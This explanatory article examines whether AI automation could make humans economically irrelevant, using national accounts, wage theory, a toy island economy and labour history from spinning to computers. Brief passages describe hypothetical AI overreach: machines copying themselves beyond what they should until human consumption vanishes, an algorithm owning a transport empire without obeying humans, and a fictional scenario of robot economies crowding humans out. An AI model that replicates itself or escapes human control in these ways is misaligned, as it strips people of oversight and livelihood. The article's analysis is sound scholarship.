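# Whether AI automation could make humans economically irrelevant

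## The claim and the economic terms behind it

Humans would become economically irrelevant if artificial intelligence (AI) advanced until machines did most of the productive work and most of the buying, leaving people as a small group of customers on whom the wider economy no longer depended. Economic relevance here means how much an economy's output, prices or direction depend on people. An early version of the idea appears in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex in which Scott Alexander imagined companies with robots as their workers, managers and owners. Alexander also raised the obvious objection that people would still be the investors who collect the profits and the consumers whom everyone is trying to please.

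*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a more recent and harsher version of the claim, in a set of fictional scenarios about how AI could kill nearly everyone. In one scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers of goods and services worldwide. People become a minority of consumers, and only a tiny fraction still matter economically, as owners of robots in places where the law allows it. Critch and Tsimerman present this as something to avoid, not as a forecast.

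The idea that AI automation could make humans economically irrelevant combines three claims: that people stop mattering as workers, then as customers, then perhaps as owners. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false.

Retired people do no paid work but still matter as customers, and cruise lines and makers of hearing aids design their products around them. If machines did every job and people lived on dividends or government payments, everyone could be in that position. Workers can also be essential to a business that sells them nothing, as seamstresses are to a garment factory that exports everything it sews. In a whole economy of this kind, electricians might remain essential for building data centres while nearly all output went into more data centres and very little into anything electricians buy. An heir who neither works nor spends much can still matter as an owner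 by deciding where a fortune goes, while a tenant with no savings today matters as a worker and a shopper but not as an owner.

In practice the three are linked, because most people buy things with their wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as workers' share of income falls, households' power to consume falls with it, unless redistribution happens on an unprecedented scale. Whether that redistribution happens is a political question, so the loss of jobs doesn't by itself imply the loss of customers.

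### Two ways to add up an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Statisticians can add it up from what buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Consumption is household spending on goods and services for their own sake. Investment is spending on things like machines, buildings and data centres in order to produce more later. Government purchases include roads and teachers' time, but not pensions, which only move money from one person to another. Net exports are exports minus imports.

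The other method is to add up incomes, since whatever a buyer spends ends up in somebody's hands. Leaving aside some taxes and the wearing out of machines:

GDP = wages + capital income

Capital income is the profit, rent and interest that owners receive. Somebody who pays $5 for a loaf of bread adds $5 to consumption. That $5 also becomes income, perhaps $3 in pay for the farmhand, miller and baker, and $2 in capital income for the owners of the farm, mill and shop.

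According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States and pay for labour is about 60%, and the labour figure has been remarkably stable for over a century. The first is a share of GDP measured as spending and the second is a share of GDP measured as income, so the two shouldn't be added. Together they indicate that people mostly produce things for other people.

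GDP counts only final purchases. A baker's flour does not count separately, because its value is already in the price of the loaf. The same applies to trade between machines. If one AI company buys an hour of computing from another and uses it up making something for sale, that purchase adds nothing further to GDP. A new data centre does count, as investment.

Alexander's essay gives the example of one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. No person buys anything from either company, but the robots still count as investment, so GDP could grow every year with consumption at zero. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026) argues that AI companies can buy from and sell to each other, and that nothing requires a human to "close the loop". In national accounting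 terms, people stop mattering as customers when consumption becomes a small share of GDP and investment makes up most of the rest.

Some losses would never appear in GDP. *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which AI competed with human game makers, points out that GDP covers the value of what people consume and the wages of those who make it, but not the satisfaction and meaning workers get from making it.

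### What decides pay

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The real wage is what an hour's pay can buy. If pay and all prices double, the real wage stays the same.

But prices rarely move together. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that when one good becomes cheaper relative to another, the second must become more expensive relative to the first. Korinek thinks advanced AI might make computers, robots and human labour cheap relative to housing, energy and food. Workers could then afford much more software but less housing.

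In textbook economics, pay in a competitive market tends towards the value of what one more worker adds. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day, and a fifth brings the total to 460. If each loaf earns the bakery $3 after ingredients, the fifth baker adds $180 a day. The bakery loses money on that baker if it pays more than $180, and if it pays much less, a rival can offer a little more and hire the baker away. Pay for all five therefore tends towards the value of those 60 extra loaves, rather than the average of 92 loaves per baker. Unions, minimum wages and employers with few rivals can all change this result, but most long-run arguments about AI and wages still rely on the same reasoning.

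Korinek uses the same idea to divide economic history into ages. Before the Industrial Revolution, the fixed resource was land. Each extra worker on the same land added less output than the last, and the population grew until one more worker added just enough to keep a worker alive. In the industrial age, people could build more machines but could not quickly produce more workers, so labour became the scarce resource. Its value rose along with output, which has grown about 20-fold in advanced countries.

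Korinek expects that in the next age, machines will be able to replace people in every task. A worker's labor would then be worth only as much as a machine that does the same job, and that value would fall as the number of machines grew. Total output would rise, but each additional worker would add less to it. This depends on machines being able to do every task. If some necessary tasks still required people, the labor of those who do them could become more valuable.

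Opportunity cost is what a resource would have produced in its best other use. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, it becomes deadly because farming in more and more regions earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. On a hypothetical field that could yield $1,000 of wheat or $5,000 of electricity, growing the wheat means giving up $5,000, however cheap the seed is. An owner who cares only about money will stop growing wheat unless people who need bread can outbid the people or machines that need electricity. The same reasoning applies to an hour of computing or of a worker's time.

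### AI agents, compute and AGI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks and transactions with little human direction. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of telling a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and leaving it to plan and make the deals.

Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, and it limits how many agents can work at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This compares hours, not the quality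 of the work, and Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) took it to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. In November 2026, Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost met it.

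The economic claim requires a broader claim that machines can do all economically valuable work at some finite cost. This is a weak condition, because a machine that did a nurse's job for ten million dollars an hour would meet it but would be too expensive to threaten any nurse's job.

In late 2026, AI agents are well short of this as workers. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard for an employee. The tasks all came from one research organisation, so the results may not carry over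 to an accounts department, for example.

AI agents have barely begun to buy things for people. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. Ordering an Uber by hand takes a median of 50 seconds, so this is a poor test of whether people would hand more tedious errands to an agent.

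Hadfield and Koh use the term "proxy consumer" for an AI agent that chooses or buys on a person's behalf. The person is still the customer, even if the agent's choices match their wishes imperfectly, so a purchase by an agent is not necessarily a step towards human irrelevance.

The claim concerns an economy in which purchases no longer serve human consumption. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of this by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and they spread until all economic activity is AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on nobody being able to reliably tell these machines from the ones without the flaw.

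### Legacy markets

People could become less important as customers even if businesses kept serving them. They would then be a legacy market, which is a group of buyers that sellers still serve but no longer depend on or design for. Households with landline telephones are an example. Phone companies still connect their calls, bill them and repair their lines, but engineers design new networks for mobile phones and data, and the industry would carry on much as before if every landline customer left.

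Many of these customers are content, but their service lasts only as long as it pays for the staff and equipment it ties up. Phone companies in several countries are now retiring their copper lines. Landline customers can switch to mobile phones, but it is less clear what people in general would switch to if they became a legacy market.

### A falling share and a falling amount

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then raise output to 10,000, and total wages rise to 100, while prices and the number of workers stay the same. Average pay has risen by two thirds, but labour's share of output has fallen from 60% to 1%. The last row of the table shows a future with the same output in which pay falls.

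| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After, with higher pay | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After, with lower pay | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |

The labour share could collapse to almost the same level whether wages rise or fall, but workers' lives would be completely different in the two cases. A collapsing labour share is therefore not enough to show that workers will be poor, nor are rising wages enough to show that people will remain economically important.

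Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In "relative disempowerment", people keep considerable wealth, or even gain some, but gradually lose influence over what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. One possible cause of absolute disempowerment is competition for land, energy and raw materials, which could leave workers worse off even in the better future in the table. If the things workers buy doubled in price, wages of 100 would buy only what 50 bought before, less than the original 60.

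Korinek proposes giving workers a small share of the extra output, which might be enough to prevent the loss. In the table's lower-pay case, bringing workers from 20 back to 60 would take 40 units, or 0.4% of output. Korinek acknowledges that the obstacle is politics.

Pay and share can move in opposite directions, so anyone testing the claim must first specify which measure of relevance they mean. The next topic is work, because wages pay for most of what most people buy. Then comes demand for services that buyers want from a human, which could hold wages up even if machines did everything else better. Consumption follows, and whether sellers need human buyers at all. The last topic is ownership, which determines who gets the 9,900.

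## What "economic relevance" could mean and how to measure it

Six measures cover most of what writers seem to mean when they say people could become economically irrelevant. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same economy.

### Six measures

Statisticians regularly publish the labour share, which is total wages divided by national income. They have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's earnings is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. The labour share doesn't show how wages are divided between rich and poor workers, and it leaves out unpaid work such as raising children.

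The ratio of the real wage to the subsistence wage shows whether people can live on what they earn. If it is below 1, a worker's pay doesn't cover the cost of bare survival. This is probably the most important measure for someone with no other income, but it ignores pensions, dividends and benefits, and it leaves out anyone who can't find a job.

One measure of economic relevance is the share of output that would be lost if everyone permanently stopped working and machines replaced them as well as they could. Nobody can observe this, so the figure has to come from a model. It depends heavily on how long the machines have had to take over, because the loss in the first week could be far larger than the loss five years later. The idea comes from the economist Pascual Restrepo, who writes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but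 that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI. The measure does not show whether people who stopped working would have anything to live on.

People's share of final spending is what people consume, including public services such as schools, divided by GDP. The weakness of this measure is that a low share in one year could just mean that people are investing to consume more later. For example, a power station built this year may heat homes for the next forty years.

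People's share of wealth is the value of everything people own, directly or through companies and pension funds, divided by the value of all assets. Governments, churches and charities hold some wealth, but people own most of the rest. That could change if machines could own property. In *The rise of the useless class*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) points out that the law already lets corporations and nations own land and money, and suggests that an algorithm might one day own a transport empire without obeying any human. People's share of wealth doesn't show how unevenly that wealth is divided among them.

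The last measure is people's power to direct production, or to stop it by withholding work. Power to direct is the share of output whose use people choose and could change. Power to stop is the output a group can hold back, multiplied by the time it would take to replace the group's members. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways people use this power today, including strikes, boycotts, donations and choosing which industries to work in. This power is the hardest of the six to measure, partly because a strike threat that succeeds never appears in strike statistics.

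Workers' power to stop production can differ greatly from the output that would be lost if they all quit. A few dozen harbour pilots can close a port, although their pay is a tiny fraction of the value of the goods that pass through it. Forced labourers may produce everything on a plantation and still be unable to stop work without risking their lives.

### A toy economy

Suppose an island has 100 people and 1,900 machines. Each person and each machine produces 10 units of goods a year without help from the other, and a person needs 4 units a year to survive.

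Output = 10 × (100 people + 1,900 machines) = 20,000

This is a simple case of the formula Restrepo derives for an economy in which machines can do all the essential work. The contributions of people and machines add together instead of multiplying each other. One more worker adds 10 units, so competition sets the wage at 10, and wages total 1,000. The other 19,000 units go to the machines' owners.

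Each islander consumes up to 100 units a year and spends any further income on more machines. Whoever receives income decides how to spend it. The table shows the island's scores under three kinds of ownership. In the third, the machines belong to companies that have no human shareholders and spend all their income on more machines.

| | Everyone owns 19 machines | One person owns all the machines | No person owns any machines |
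|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Real wage ÷ subsistence wage | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Output lost if all people stopped working | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| People's share of final spending | 50% | 5.5% | 5% |
| People's share of wealth | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Power to direct output | 100%, spread evenly | 100%, of which one person has 95% | 5% |
| Power to stop output | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With equal ownership, each islander receives 10 units in wages and 190 from machines, and consumes 100 of the 200. If one islander owns all the machines, the other 99 consume 10 units each and the owner consumes 100, so total consumption is 1,090 units, or about 5.5% of output.

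Changing who owns the machines doesn't affect any of the measures that concern work, but it can cut people's share of spending by a factor of ten. People's share of wealth is 100% whether everybody owns the machines or one islander does, even though the other 99 own nothing in the second case. Those 99 live exactly as they would if no person owned any machines, except for the political difference that they might be able to tax, persuade or outvote a human owner.

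### Why a worker can earn a wage and still not be missed

On the island, the labour share and the share of output lost if everybody stopped working are both 5%. They match only because people and machines there produce independently of each other. In the earlier bakery example, five bakers make 460 loaves a day and each earns the value of 60 loaves, which is what the fifth baker adds. Their combined pay is worth 300 loaves, or 65% of output. But if all five left, the bakery would lose all 460 loaves.

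Pay depends on what one more worker adds, so it doesn't measure how much production would fall without any workers. In today's economy, as in the bakery, far more than labour's share of output would disappear if nobody went to work.

The islanders earn two and a half times what they need to survive, and their employers aren't overpaying, because each islander adds 10 units. But 100 more machines would replace the entire human workforce. If the number of machines grew by 10% a year, adding them would take a little over six months.

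The labour share can also be much higher than the output at stake. Suppose a law requires a human attendant on every driverless train, and the attendants do nothing that the train can't do without them. Their wages could be most of what the railway earns. If the law lapsed and the attendants left, the trains would carry just as many passengers.

### What writers mean by irrelevance

Harari's "useless class" consists of people who are unemployable because algorithms do everything an employer might want from them better than they can. The measure closest to this definition is the output that would be lost if people stopped working. Harari expects that technology will probably make it feasible to feed and support these people without any effort from them, so being useless in this sense does not imply being poor. He also describes the class as having no economic, political or even artistic value,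 but these are separate claims that need separate arguments.

Harari and the psychologist Kahneman discussed the political part in a 2015 conversation on the website Edge. Harari argued that ordinary people gained power in the 19th and 20th centuries because armies needed them as soldiers and factories needed them as workers, and that mass medicine might not outlast that need. Kahneman asked about the risk of conflict, since people without work can still kill. Harari replied that superfluous people can cause trouble but can't really change things, citing the failed peasant uprisings of the Middle Ages.

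The example is awkward for the economic half of the argument. Medieval peasants grew the food their lords needed to survive, so they were about as economically necessary as any group has been, yet they had little power. Being needed may help people gain power, but it isn't enough on its own.

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, distinguishes economic importance from political power. He argues that the people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but lacked political power. Many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016, in his account, had political power but feared losing their economic worth. Harari thinks irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation. One reason might be that exploiters need the people they exploit, who can therefore threaten to withhold their labor.

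*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024; also published as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*) centres on this leverage. It argues that since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class to compete with their rivals, which has given them reasons to educate people and allow them some freedom. A strike in an important sector forces the government to pay attention. Citizens can also credibly promise that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. If AI could do all the work that keeps the economy running and the military powerful, people would lose both kinds of leverage. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series that includes a revised version of this essay, compares states in that position to resource-rich states that neglect their citizens.

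On this definition, people could become irrelevant while living in luxury. L Rudolf L says that with sufficiently strong AI the risk isn't a lack of material comfort. By L Rudolf L's calculation, if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 once their wealth had doubled 16 times. Those 16 doublings wouldn't take long in an economy that doubled every few months.

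Some readers on LessWrong objected that there would be much less to worry about if extreme abundance met everybody's material needs. L Rudolf L agreed that abundance would probably meet those needs, but only if humans stayed in control and something still held back despotism.

Another objection is that people have leverage outside work. Pensioners can't strike, but in democracies they vote, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. L Rudolf L accepts that democracy is the best thing people have in their favour, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Pensioners are also imperfect evidence, because they live in countries that still need their children to work. We don't yet know whether voters can keep their power when the state needs nobody's labour.

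Nottingham's blog post *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share? Does that matter?* begins by treating people's share of wages as a form of influence. One way to protect that share, which Nottingham takes from the economists Korinek and Suh, is to reserve "nostalgic jobs" such as priest and judge for humans. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing, but society would give up an increasing fraction of its potential output. Nottingham dislikes sacrificing growth so that people already in these jobs can collect more than their work is worth. The post also points out that high human wages are an incentive to automate, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will keep finding new tasks.

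Nottingham's doubt about whether wage share matters seems justified for reserved jobs. A judge whose job exists only because the law bans machine judges depends on whoever can change that law. The judge's wage would result from people's political influence and would add little to it.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) makes a share equivalent to power by definition. It defines "human economic power" as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans, counting what AGI systems earn as labour income too:

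human economic power = human wages ÷ (human wages + AGI wages)

If the machines' income on the island counts as AGI wages, the formula gives 5% no matter who owns the machines. The result is the same even if 100 islanders own all of them and decide what to do with all the output. The formula is useful for describing where income comes from, but calling the result power would be misleading.

### Worth and welfare

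Economic relevance is also different from human worth. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls it a mistake to equate human worth with market demand for labour. In Ruan's view, friendship, parenting and moral judgment can remain deeply valuable even when nobody pays for them or machines can imitate some of what they produce. Harari's phrase is memorable partly because it blurs the distinction between economic relevance and human worth.

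Welfare, or how well people's lives go, is harder to separate from relevance. An islander who receives 200 units a year is much better off than one who receives 10, although both matter equally little as workers. But this does not necessarily mean that relevance is unimportant as long as people have enough income.

The main reply is that bargaining power affects people's incomes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that higher output per worker can raise wages, lower prices or shorten hours, but it can also raise profits or reduce jobs. The outcome depends partly on who owns the technology, how governments tax it, and whether workers can bargain collectively and influence how firms use it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from work by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson, and adds that software that manages workers individually can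 break up groups that used to bargain together.

Ruan's view is compatible with this reply, since Ruan counts bargaining power among the things work provides, along with identity, social connection and status. People's welfare might depend on whether anyone needs their labour, even though their worth doesn't. The islanders who own 19 machines each are comfortable as long as they can keep them, but a strike that cut output by 5% would do little to stop someone from taking the machines.

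Income may not make up for everything people lose with their work, either. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research suggesting that generous welfare payments did not soften the political backlash to earlier waves of disruptive technology. One explanation in that literature is that workers had lost status, which money may not restore.

### Common errors

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work, so it can fall without workers becoming poorer, although people often read a low share as poverty. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that the labour share will fall steeply after full automation, and calls it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. The second claim is about workers' relative position and does not imply that they will be poorer than they are today.

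High wages also do not show that workers have power. If every person and every machine on the island produced 100 units instead of 10, wages would rise to 25 times subsistence, but a general strike would still reduce output by only 5%. A more useful measure of a well-paid group's power is how long it would take to replace them.

People can own wealth without controlling it. Many workers own shares through a pension fund, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. In the toy economy, owners decided how to use their income. Suppose instead that the islanders handed all their machines to a manager, human or AI, whom they couldn't dismiss. They would still own 100% of the wealth, but they would direct only the half of output that they consume, and less if the manager also decided how much to pay them. People can also have control without ownership, as when voters who own no power stations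 elect a government that limits what the stations can charge.

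## What labour markets have paid for since the Industrial Revolution

Employers pay extra for a skill when they need it and few people have it. A machine can eliminate that premium by doing the skilled task. It can also raise the premium by doing the rest of the work cheaply, because output is then limited by the part that still needs a person. Both have happened many times since the 18th century, sometimes to the same trade within a generation. The dates in the table are rough, and the periods overlap.

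| Period | Work that machines made cheap | Work that became scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1850 | Spinning, then weaving | Keeping pace with machines, building and repairing them |
| 1850–1920 | Lifting, hauling and feeding machines | Reading plans and gauges, keeping accounts |
| 1920–1970 | Connecting calls, adding up columns of figures | Secretarial, sales and other office work |
| 1970 onwards | Calculation, filing, repetitive assembly | Solving unfamiliar problems, managing and persuading people |

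### Craft skill and factory discipline

Before factories, most workers sold either strength or a craft. Strength was common, so it paid less than a craft, which took years to learn. *Seven Centuries of Building Wages* (Phelps Brown and Hopkins, 1955) found that English building craftsmen earned about 50% more than their labourers from the early 15th century until the First World War, a period when no bricklaying machine came into general use.

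Mechanised spinning raised one worker's output about 500-fold and required less skill, according to Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* (2021). Hand spinners lost their livelihoods. Weavers did very well at first, because the plentiful yarn increased demand for their work. But their real wages more than halved in the first two decades of the 1800s, according to the economist Natasha Sarin, who spoke at a New York Times round table summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

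By Edward Baines's count, published in 1835, Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with 100,000 twenty years later, so the power loom probably didn't start the fall in handloom weavers' wages. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and good wages had drawn in many new weavers. When workers earn a premium because their work is a bottleneck, but the work is easy to learn, new entrants can remove that premium even without a machine.

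Factory owners paid workers to arrive on time and keep pace all day. One waterwheel or steam engine drove a whole floor of machines, so a worker who came late left expensive equipment idle. Gregory Clark (1994) argues in *Factory Discipline* that discipline succeeded mainly by making people work harder, and that workers accepted it because they earned more than they would have at their own pace.

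### Engels' pause

In the 1840s, Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich while workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) tested this in *Engels' pause* by comparing output per worker with real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half in the mid-19th, then returned to its earlier level by about 1900.

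Allen explains the two phases with a growth model in which savings come from property income. New technology raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners reinvested their profits until the stock of machines and buildings caught up with what the technology required. After that, wages rose in line with output. This wage growth depends on the new machines needing workers to run them.

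Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of British GDP and found a much smaller gap. In 1820, output per worker was 15.9% above its 1770 level and real wages were 11.6% above theirs. Crafts also objects to the way Allen calculated labour's share, which should be:

labour share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

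Allen divided wages by the cost of living instead of the price of what Britain produced. Suppose the price of cloth halves while the price of bread stays the same. A mill worker on the same money wage can buy no more bread, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay that wage. Dividing wages by the cost of living therefore tracks the worker's standard of living, but labour's share of the mill's income depends on the price of cloth.

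Using output prices in his formula, Crafts found that labour's share of income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. Profits also took a growing share of income in Crafts's figures, but at the expense of landlords.

Workers saw little of the gains, even if employers weren't keeping them, partly because British export prices were falling fast and foreign buyers of cotton cloth got some of the benefit. At home, war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive, as The Economist's *Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented* points out. The population was also growing quickly, and *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the whole pause to this population growth. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

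Historians still disagree about how much wages rose. Crafts cites two rival estimates that put the rise between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, but sees no good reason to prefer them. Even the higher figure comes to only about 0.6% a year. The claim that living standards improved slowly is therefore much safer than the claim that machines shifted income from workers to factory owners.

According to The Economist, mass unemployment never arrived. The number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest. But employment figures can hide a fall in demand for labour. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek notes that nearly all adults who can work do, so a lasting fall in demand mostly lowers wages rather than the number of jobs. Handloom weavers, for example, stayed in work for decades while their trade died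 out.

### Schooling and the office

By the early 20th century, employers were paying a large premium for schooling. Electric motors and new machinery had taken over much of labourers' work hauling materials and feeding machines. The remaining jobs more often involved reading gauges and blueprints or keeping equipment running. Large companies also needed people to write letters, send invoices and keep accounts.

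In *Education and Income in the Early Twentieth Century* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz measured the payoff to schooling using the 1915 Iowa state census, which recorded people's income and education. Men earned about 11% more for each extra year of high school or college. Some of this difference came from moving into better-paid occupations, but men with more schooling also earned more within blue-collar work. The figure probably overstates the effect of schooling itself, since children who stayed in school longer may have been abler or had richer parents.

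A premium this large gave families a good reason to keep children in school. According to Goldin and Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), 9% of American youths graduated from high school in 1910 and about half did in 1940. The title comes from the economist Jan Tinbergen, who thought of the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers as the result of a race in which new technology raises demand for skilled people and schools raise the supply. The gap widens when demand grows faster than supply. Korinek cites Katz and Murphy (1992), who found that in the later 20th century the supply of educated Americans grew but demand for them grew faster.

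### What happened to the telephone operators

Early telephone callers lifted the receiver and told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator plugged a cord into the right socket. By 1920 operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. The work got harder as the network grew. A town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible connections, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. Large cities had several exchanges, so one call could occupy two operators.

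Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, took decades to adopt the technology widely. It mechanised more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, and cities switched over in different years. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that hadn't. The Great Depression hit both groups, so the comparison largely removes its effect.

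The new switches eliminated most of a city's operator jobs. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as they would have been without them. Growth in secretarial work and lower-skilled service jobs, such as restaurant work, made up for the lost positions.

Women who were already operators did worse. Many married and changed their surnames, which made them hard to trace between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross followed them using genealogists' family trees. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations, or not working, than operators from cities that had not. Marriage alone can't explain this, since women in both sets of cities married.

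The difference likely arose because an 18-year-old in 1930 could take a typing course instead of applying to the telephone exchange, while an experienced operator had skills and seniority that were of little use to any other employer in town. Economists for Inclusive Prosperity's *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar pattern in severe disruptions generally, where at least the children of displaced workers found better jobs. An economy can therefore recover from automation even if the workers it displaced never do.

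But this was one occupation in a large economy, and AT&T spread the change over two decades. If the same machine had also been able to type letters and serve lunch, young women in 1930 would have had far fewer other jobs to choose from.

### Computers and routine tasks

Computers later automated much office work, as the switches had automated telephone operation. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a programmer can write down explicit rules for it. Adding up a payroll and fitting the same part to every car on an assembly line are both routine. Writing a legal brief and cleaning a cluttered room are not, although almost anyone can clean a room.

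"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) combined the US government's descriptions of what each occupation involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. In industries that computerised faster, workers did less routine work and more problem-solving and communication. The pattern held among people with the same education. The paper estimates that these changes explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks done within the same occupation. Secretaries, for example, could spend less time retyping drafts and more time organising.

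As computing became cheaper, companies bought more of it. Analysts and managers could draw on far more calculation in each hour of work, which made good ones more valuable. Computers didn't take over the work of cleaners and care workers either, but their pay stayed low because so many people can do these jobs. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, notes that real wages fell among American workers without a college degree after 1980, even as they became a smaller part of the workforce. Their wages fell because demand for their work was shrinking faster than their share of the workforce.

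From the 1980s, social skills became more valuable as well. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also compared two groups of young Americans surveyed about two decades apart, and found that social skills improved the later group's employment and pay more than the earlier group's.

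Deming's explanation is that people in a team trade tasks, each doing more of what they are relatively good at, and that social skill makes this trading easier. A hospital ward gains little from a brilliant specialist if nobody can work with them. Computers could follow rules but could not read a colleague's mood or adjust to a change of plan, so people still did this work.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

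Pay rose in some routine jobs, although it should have fallen if computers replaced routine work. Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Forty years ago, both spent their days recording and checking figures, and both seemed bound to become obsolete. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third between 1980 and 2018, but their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. The number of inventory clerks grew, but their pay fell.

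*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) attributes the difference to which tasks computers took over. It defines expertise as knowledge that a job requires and few people have. In a lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), they compare crossing guards, whose median pay was $36,370, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but most adults could learn to be a crossing guard in a day.

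Suppose a clerk spends half the day typing in receipts, which many people would do for $15 an hour, and the other half finding errors in the accounts, which is worth $45 an hour. The clerk earns an average of $30 an hour. The remaining work is worth $45 an hour if software takes over the typing, but only $15 if it finds the errors instead.

In practice, these prices would move. Clerks who no longer type can check twice as many accounts, so companies need fewer of them unless they want much more checking. If software finds the errors instead, anyone who can type can apply, and companies may hire more people at the lower wage. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the predicted effects for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

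| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Average expertise | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| Simple | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

To test this, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of tasks from the wording of official US job descriptions in 1977 and 2018, assuming that describing expert work takes rarer, more specialised words. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed simple tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it had removed expert tasks.

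Vocabulary is an indirect measure of expertise, and average pay can be misleading. If the least skilled third of bookkeepers leave, the occupation's average pay goes up even if nobody gets a raise. A 40% rise is probably too large for this effect alone to explain, but it doesn't show how the typical bookkeeper of 1980 fared, because the occupation's later wage data leave out the people who lost their jobs, as with the telephone operators.

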